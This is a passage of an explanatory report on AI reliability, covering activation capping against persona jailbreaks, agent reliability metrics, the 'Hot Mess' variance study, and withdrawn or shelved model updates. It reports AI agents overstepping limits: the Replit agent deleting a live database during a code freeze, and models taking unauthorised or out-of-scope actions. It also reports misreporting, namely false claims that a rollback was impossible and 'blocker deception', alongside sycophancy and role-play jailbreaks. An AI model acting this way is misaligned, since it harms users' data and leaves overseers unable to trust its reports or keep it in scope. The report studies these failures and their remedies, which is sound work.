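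Capping had to cover several layers to be useful. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The researchers did not report capping results for Gemma. They capped every token in the conversation, not just the latest one. Earlier tokens matter because later ones draw on them through attention. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, calculate that the 101st token in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 attention connections to earlier tokens.

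### Effect on harmful replies and ability

The main test used 1,100 attacks that told the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Without capping, such attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models. When asked the same kind of question without a character, the models gave harmful replies 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, or by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Given the original success rates, even a 60% cut would leave 26% to 35% of attacks successful, so capping could not be a model's only protection. The researchers appear to have used the same attacks and ability tests to choose the settings and to report the result, so the reduction may be smaller on new attacks.

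Four benchmarks tested instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. The chosen settings caused almost no loss in ability, and some settings slightly improved a score. These overall scores can hide flips in individual answers.

The effect of capping on scores may also depend on the serving software. In a related experiment, the researchers applied capping in vLLM because it was faster than the software they had used before, and scores were consistently 2% to 3% lower. A company would probably need similarly fast software to offer capping to many users.

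The case studies tested longer conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen had drifted far from the assistant character and told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen gave more measured answers, and Llama acknowledged the user's distress and suggested seeking contact with other people.

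These replays show that capping can change a dangerous reply, but there are too few to estimate how often it would. The users' messages were also fixed in advance, whereas a real user might react to a more cautious answer by pressing harder or leaving.

If the model's position stayed in the normal range, capping would also do little to prevent harm from the assistant character itself, such as constant agreement with a user's false belief.

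### Role-play and creative writing

Many people want a model to play a character other than the assistant. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined Reddit posts about Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters. Users described using it to develop their own characters, write fan fiction and get past writer's block. A cap that pulled every character towards a consultant or reviewer could make the service much less useful to them.

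None of the four benchmarks measured fiction or role-play, so how much capping impairs them is unknown. In the replay of the insider-trading conversation, Qwen still played the information broker but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. This suggests that some role-play survives capping, but it does not show whether a capped model could still write a convincing villain in a novel.

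A developer could use a lower threshold for a storytelling service, but that would weaken the protection against attacks, which also begin by asking the model to play a character. Some people who use such a service for companionship may be the vulnerable users whom capping is meant to protect.

### Use in products

It is unclear whether any company uses activation capping in a product. Anthropic's summary describes only a research demonstration, built with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, where visitors can compare a normal model with a capped one. Lu and colleagues describe production use as an open challenge.

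The models they tested were well below the frontier even in January 2026, and none reasoned at length before answering. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, from October 2026, applies the technique to the reasoning tokens of a model that might exploit flaws in how its work is scored. It sets upper and lower limits along directions other than the assistant axis, so it does not show whether a reasoning model stays in character over a long conversation.

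Like Johnson and Huo's monitor, capping needs internal vectors that customers of a commercial model cannot access. Ding and colleagues tested an alternative that customers could use, inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and showed the expected answer format. This restored the usual style in nearly all the models they measured. Placebo exchanges suggested that much of the benefit may come from the interruption rather than the reminder's content.

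## Agents that keep the rules in some runs and break them in others

An agent acts on real systems, so one bad run can do damage that a later, better run does not repair. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database when he had forbidden changes.

The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He was trying out the agent in what NDTV calls a 12-day coding experiment. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent ignored both instructions and deleted the production database, which holds the live application's data.

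Lemkin then asked for an explanation. The agent wrote that it had violated explicit instructions and "panicked instead of thinking", and it rated the damage at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Such answers are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will usually produce a plausible reason when asked for one.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces posts from 18 July in which Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) says that he recovered the data manually.

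Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on 20 July that such a deletion "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund, promised an investigation and described several remedies:

- Replit began to separate development databases from production databases automatically, so that an agent working on the software cannot reach live data.
- It was building staging environments, where developers can try out changes before they go live.
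- Users can restore a backup with one click if the agent makes a mistake.
- A new planning mode will let users discuss changes with the agent without any risk to their code.

Separating the databases is probably the most useful of these, because it protects the live data even when the agent ignores its instructions. The restore button limits the damage afterwards, and users who know about it don't have to rely on the agent to tell them whether recovery is possible. The planning mode helps only while the user stays in it.

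Nobody appears to have rerun Lemkin's session from the same point, so the incident doesn't show how often the agent would have broken the freeze. Estimating that rate takes repeated runs of the same task.

### Outcome consistency

Six Princeton researchers cite the Replit deletion in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* as a reason to measure more than average success. The paper, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

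The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the researchers used the 165 in its validation set. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds under a written policy. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the model supported that setting.

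Twelve metrics, each from 0 to 1, cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The one closest to a flip rate is outcome consistency:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (2p_t - 1)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, and $p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task $t$. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the success rate is 50%. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1 - 4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$.

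A task that the agent completes in 90% of runs scores $(1.8 - 1)^2 = 0.64$. At a success rate of 50%, the score is zero because the result of the next run is as uncertain as it can be. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since $(0 - 1)^2$ is also 1.

The consistency metric deliberately counts steady failure as consistent. If an agent always fails at the same tasks, its developers can identify those tasks and either fix the failures or assign the tasks to people. They can't do this if it fails at different tasks each time. But a high score means little without the agent's success rate.

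Each task was also run only five times, so its score can take only three values: 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time would average 0.2 when its true score is zero, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would average 0.71 when its true score is 0.64. The published scores therefore make unstable agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

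### The order of actions

Two runs can reach the same result through very different actions. The paper measures how similar the actions are with two forms of trajectory consistency. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other compares the order of the actions.

If an agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests in the next, the action frequencies are identical and the first score is 1. The researchers measure the difference in order by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, dividing that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. Here the change takes two replacements in a sequence of four actions, so the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

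The agents scored much higher on frequency than on order, which matters because many rules are about order. Lemkin's instruction, for example, was to show a change before making it. An agent that makes the change first takes the same two actions but breaks the instruction. Neither score measures whether the actions follow a rule, so an agent that always made the change first would still count as perfectly consistent.

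Resource consistency measures how much time, money and computation vary between runs of the same task. These varied widely, especially on GAIA, where the agents had to navigate the web on their own. The paper combines outcome, trajectory and resource consistency into one score, weighting the three equally.

### Changed wording and failing tools

Robustness is an agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its success rate under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when the instructions are reworded has a prompt robustness of 60/80 = 0.75.

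The researchers had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They also changed the format of the data, for example by writing 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM, and made tools fail with timeouts and server errors.

Most models handled the new formats and failing tools well, but rewording affected some much more than others. Accuracy fell more on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most of the leading models lost little. An agent that misreads a GAIA question can end up running an entirely different web search, whereas an airline request in τ-bench usually allows only a few valid actions.

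The test of failing tools may have been mild. The researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, but in their published outline of the code, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it passes an error to the agent. If the software ran that way, the agent saw an error in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of its calls.

Some of the losses from rewording may occur because the new wording leaves out information. In one published example, "3 checked bags" became three bags, with no mention of checking them. That example uses a different rewording style from the main results, but GPT-4o wrote the rewordings in both styles.

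The paper argues that its metrics could have given early warning of the Replit deletion, though the researchers did not test Replit's agent. It proposes testing whether an agent still obeys a ban on deleting the database when the ban is reworded. That test is sensible, but the prompt metric as defined compares success rates, so an agent that completed its task while breaking the ban could still score 1. A developer would need to count violations under each wording.

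### Why safety is outside the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers calculate safety separately:

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Suppose an agent destroys a database, a high-severity violation, in 1% of its tasks and otherwise follows every rule. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If its other three scores were all 0.8, including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to 0.85, making the agent look more reliable.

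The researchers therefore treat safety as a hard limit that good scores elsewhere cannot offset. The safety score combines how often violations occur with how severe they are, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. Anyone deciding whether to use an agent should look at the number of severe violations directly.

GPT-4o checked the record of each τ-bench run for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks, and exceptions to policy made under pressure from the customer. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The newest leading models broke the rules least often, and severe violations were rare.

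It is hard to tell how rare severe violations are, because each model completed only 130 runs (26 tasks with five runs each). Even if a model had no severe violations in those runs, its true rate could still be about 2%. The scale is also lenient. The instructions given to GPT-4o describe a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, with exposed personal data as an example, but the calculation counts those scores as medium.

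Other tests have found rule-breaking in a larger share of runs. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute also found that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra took out-of-scope actions in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). At either rate, a single run would probably have shown no rule-breaking.

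### Results for the 15 models

Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent*, an online results page, gives two sets of scores for GPT-5.5. The higher set is probably from τ-bench, where the paper finds agents generally more consistent.

| GPT-5.5 | Lower set (probably GAIA) | Higher set (probably τ-bench) |
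|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Consistency is the lowest of the three components in the lower set. A safety score of 0.96 could mean severe violations in 4% of tasks or minor ones in 16%.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more between runs. Another possible reason is that a weak model fails some tasks every time, which raises its outcome consistency score. The researchers also found that some models became more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, probably because they kept failing.

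Predictability depends on whether an agent can tell a good run from a bad one. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude models, but every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. On that benchmark, most agents' confidence scores separated successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

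An operator therefore can't expect an agent to report its own bad runs. Replit's agent made a similar mistake about the rollback when it stated as fact something it could have checked.

Errors in a benchmark can make an agent look worse than it is. For example, an agent that solves a task correctly will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Accuracy and calibration were better on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the full 50. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so faulty tasks don't explain the low consistency.

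The researchers argue that better models would make this approach unnecessary only if they reached perfect accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They say no current agent is close to that on realistic tasks. They also accept that variety can be useful, for example in brainstorming, and suggest leaving out consistency metrics that conflict with an agent's purpose.

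The study used only one set of supporting software per benchmark, and a different set might change the results. Its newest model is from May 2026, so the study does not include GPT-6 Astra.

### The chance of succeeding every time

Companies that run an agent without supervision may care most about whether it succeeds every time. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of this, pass^k ("pass hat k"), when they introduced τ-bench in 2024. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ runs of a task. If it succeeds with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent,

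$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has an 81% chance of succeeding in both of two runs, 59% in all of five and 43% in all of eight. The older measure pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs, which for the same agent is almost 100% for eight. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but not an airline, which can't make several attempts at cancelling a passenger's flight and keep the best one.

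A benchmark's pass^k is the average over its tasks, so it depends on how the failures are spread across them. The table compares four imaginary agents.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes 60% of tasks and never the rest | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 0.04 | 8% |
| Has a 90% chance on every task | 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| Always fails | 0% | 1 | 0% |

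The first agent has a slightly higher pass^5 than the third, although its accuracy is 30 points lower. The last agent scores zero, which corrects the main oddity of outcome consistency. But pass^k alone cannot distinguish an agent that sometimes fails from one that always fails, so the two measures are most useful together.

The most recent scores appear to be in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a blog post by Toloka, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Toloka ran 18 models five times on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best pass^5 (the share of tasks completed successfully in all five runs) at 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 36%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open-weight model, reached 33%. Most of the others scored below 20%, and three were close to zero.

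The best agent's pass^5, its chance of succeeding in all five runs of a task, is 52%. If every task were equally hard, that would mean a success rate of about 88% per run. Toloka describes the agent as roughly a coin flip, which is misleading because an agent with a 50% chance of success in each run would have a pass^5 of only 3%.

The tasks were probably not equally hard, though. Toloka reports that GPT-5.5 reaches only about 60% on the most generous scoring. If that means at least one success in five runs, then about 40% of tasks failed every time, and only about 8% succeeded in some runs but not others. Most of GPT-5.5's failures would then be consistent errors, and the developers would need to find out what the agent misunderstands. Toloka sells the kind of data that could correct such misunderstandings, so an independent repeat would be useful.

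### Separating steady errors from random ones

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure how much of a model's error is random and how much is systematic. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

They split error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ between runs. Their coding benchmark, SWE-bench, gives the simplest example. The agent has to fix a fault in a program, and automatic tests check the fix. If a test passes in a share $p$ of the runs, then

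$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The study's main measure is variance divided by total error, which the researchers call error-incoherence.

| Test passes in | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 runs | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 15 of 30 runs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 3 of 30 runs | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
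| No runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

For a single test, the variance share equals the pass rate. It rises as the agent gets better at that test, so a high share is not a bad sign in itself. For a group of tests, the researchers add up the variance and divide it by the total error. The share is high if most failures are on tests the agent usually passes, and low if most are on tests it never passes.

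Outcome consistency also uses the variance $p(1-p)$, so it is 0.64 for pass rates of both 90% and 10%. The variance share describes only the errors, so it is 90% at the first pass rate and 10% at the second.

#### Reasoning length and difficulty

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included SWE-bench and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, with at least 30 runs of each. For the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from changes in the input.

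The variance share was larger for questions that the models reasoned about for longer. On SWE-bench, it also rose with the number of actions. The evidence is weaker for the multiple-choice safety questions, because the paper shows additional results only for question sets with a noticeable trend.

Questions that need long reasoning are usually harder, and the models got more of them wrong. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers divided the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the variance share was much higher in the longer one. Difficulty can't explain this gap, since both halves answer the same question. But long reasoning may not be the cause either, because a run may become long after the model has already gone wrong.

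On one safety question about how it would respond to being disconnected, Sonnet 4 changed its choice between two options in almost every run. The researchers picked this example because it had one of the highest variances in the set, so it is not typical.

#### Model size

The researchers studied the effect of size using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. The variance share also fell with size on easy questions, but it stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call this last trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family followed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest general knowledge questions.

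The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that these models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The largest model had only about five million parameters, so this is weak evidence about commercial agents.

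The results on model size broadly agree with the Princeton finding that larger models are not always more consistent, but they don't mean that larger models are worse. If a small model makes 40 steady errors and 10 random ones, and a large model makes 5 of each, the variance share rises from 20% to 50% even though the number of random errors halves.

#### Disputes over the conclusion

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Users of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, dispute this in several replies.

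In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to measuring incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, even though it is nearly always right and could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM adds that Anthropic's paper largely assumes models don't deceive people about their goals.

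Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replies that having a model with so little bias would be a much better position to be in. Bias here means distance from what people intended, so a model with very little bias would be unlikely to have a harmful goal. He also expects measured trends in errors to predict the behaviour of very advanced systems better than thought experiments do.

The reply works only if the tests measure what people intended, which benchmarks with an answer key mostly do. But a model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere would have a small measured bias. The researchers say that their tasks had no serious mismatch between the training goal and the intended one, and that where there is such a mismatch, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore more informative about mistakes on well-defined tasks than about hidden goals.

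*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion even if one accepts the definition. It focuses on the comparison between questions with short reasoning and those with long reasoning. The split within each question partly answers this criticism because it holds the question fixed, but it does not establish the direction of causation.

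*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the measurements but argues that "incoherence" combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies. Random choices between two plausible plans could produce the same variance share as a small early mistake that grows over many steps. A lower temperature might help with the random choices, while the growing mistake might require a check after each step.

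#### Reducing the variance

Allowing the models to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. This is consistent with the higher share in long runs, because a larger allowance may give a model more room to correct its mistakes, while a run that is unusually long for its question may be one in which the model had difficulty.

Averaging several runs had a larger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging four answers cut it to about a quarter, but bias stayed the same.

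Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging over several attempts is often impractical for agents, because their actions change the world, which can't be reset between attempts. A company could instead run several copies of an agent on a test database and compare their proposed changes before applying any to live data. This comparison, which the study did not test, would catch a deletion that only one copy proposed but miss one that they all proposed.

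## Model updates that were withdrawn, repaired or held back

A change to a model or its servers can affect every user at once, including people for whom the old version worked well. Developers can use a release gate to stop a bad update before it goes out, or a rollback to undo it afterwards. They can also use a staged rollout, giving the update to a small group first and then to more people if nothing goes wrong.

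OpenAI and Anthropic have each described in detail a failure that their tests missed. In a third case, OpenAI held a model back from release, but it has disclosed much less about its reasons.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

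OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, reconstructs the episode. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the hidden instructions the model receives before a conversation), which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

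In an early assessment, OpenAI traces the problem to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The update had passed through several checks before release:

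| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

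The expert testers did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good numbers. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, but now says this was the wrong call.

The user trial was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings the update had added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval will probably score well on a test that measures approval. A larger trial would have reduced the random error in the result but not this bias.

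OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model so clearly at odds with its own specification.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release. It had previously used its tests for some of these problems mainly to track progress. Under the new rule, a rough measurement or a tester's impression can be enough to stop an update, even when the user trial looks good.

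It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers for feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce subtle updates too, and to list their known limitations.

A slower rollout might have limited the damage. OpenAI monitored the update closely for two days, but only after everyone had it. If it had paused at 5% of users, the sycophantic version would have reached about 25 million people a week instead of up to 500 million. But the small trial had not revealed the problem, so a pause would have helped only if staff had looked for something other than user approval.

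### Three faults in serving Claude

A model that has passed its release tests can still give bad answers if the servers that run it are faulty. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how three such faults degraded replies from Claude models in August and early September 2025.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Correction began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
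| Servers produced out-of-place tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Software dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September |

#### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. A routing error sent some shorter requests to those servers, where they got worse replies. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

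The share of people affected was larger than the usual share of requests affected. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even a constant error rate of 0.8%, with independent errors, would give someone who sent 50 messages a 33% chance of at least one error. In practice the errors clustered because a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before, so some users got a run of bad replies while others noticed nothing.

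Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic has published the share of requests affected only for the routing fault, so the extent of the other two faults is unknown.

#### Out-of-place tokens

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belong in the text. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

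#### The missing best token

The third fault came from an attempt to repair an older one. When Claude writes a token, the software first discards very unlikely options and then draws from the rest. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes discarded the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround.

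In late August 2025 they rewrote this part of the software and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper error in the approximate method the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method returned completely wrong results.

Dropping the most likely token can reverse an answer. If "true" has a probability of 73% and "false" has 27%, dropping "true" leaves only "false". Whether the fault appeared depended on the batch size, the operations that ran before and after it, and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

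Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. After user reports suggested that Opus 3 had the same problem, it rolled back the change for that model on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too. It then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which made the service slightly less efficient.

#### Why the tests missed them

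Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and gives them to small "canary" groups before releasing them widely. These checks did not catch the faults in time. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still answer benchmark questions correctly. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random.

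A fault that affects few requests is also hard to see in an average. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, its overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which would hide the drop. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by 3.2 points. Such a test might detect that, but only if its questions were routed the same way as users' requests.

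A small canary group may also produce too few rated replies to reveal a harmful change before it goes to everyone. If 5% of replies are normally bad and a change raises that to 5.8%, a developer would need about 12,500 rated replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The routing fault was even harder to catch in a release check because a later, routine change to how traffic was distributed made it serious. Anthropic did not immediately connect that change with the rise in complaints. The GPT-4o update also combined changes that had looked harmless separately.

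#### Monitoring after the faults

Anthropic has developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones, and has added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service and develop better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

The character check would probably catch another Thai greeting, but it can't catch a fluent wrong answer. Continuous testing of the live service could, and it would work much better if Anthropic reported the results for each group of servers separately. In the example above, sending 200 questions to each group would probably reveal the 20-point gap, which almost disappears in the overall average.

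Rollbacks and repairs also need monitoring because they reach users in stages. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) on 17 September, but according to the postmortem, the routing repair was not complete on Amazon Bedrock until the next day.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update of its most capable model, in October 2026. On 28 September, it said it had dropped the plan. Most of what is public about the decision comes from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems.

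In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a task without asking the user for permission, and it used external tools when this could be unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it also misreported what it had and had not done, and showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did.

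GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways, such as being less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. For example, an agent that meets a locked folder might stop and ask, or look for another way in. Training that rewards finished tasks could encourage the second response, but OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause.

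#### The tests and the standard

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work. OpenAI does not appear to have published the standard it used, the number of test runs or the failure rates, so an outsider can't tell whether the model failed one test badly or several by a small margin.

OpenAI's tests of the previous model give some idea of what such a standard might cover. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model respects warnings and automatic reviews, whether it deceives users about coding work, and what it does when a search tool is broken. Another test leaves an exploitable shortcut near a difficult problem to see whether the model takes it.

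OpenAI built a test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The test gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

The ranking was reversed in a different test, in which the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation, as Mint also reports. The 0% figure therefore describes behaviour on only one set of tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

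OpenAI released GPT-5.6 despite reporting in its system card that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended during coding tasks. OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because that model had a larger decline in staying in scope, or because the company applied a stricter standard after the Hugging Face attack, but it is impossible to say which without the figures.

#### GPT-6.2 Astra

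OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, together with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. When it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had already paused training of its most capable systems because of an incident involving a different model. It resumed training shortly before the November release, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

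The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those that simulate work by agents. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, an agent might write a program, find that it cannot run the tests, and report the program as finished without mentioning this. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception".

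The omissions resemble one of the two faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show whether reporting improved between the shelved model and the released one. OpenAI is investigating the cause of the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Early versions were also easier to persuade to break their rules, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which requests they refuse.

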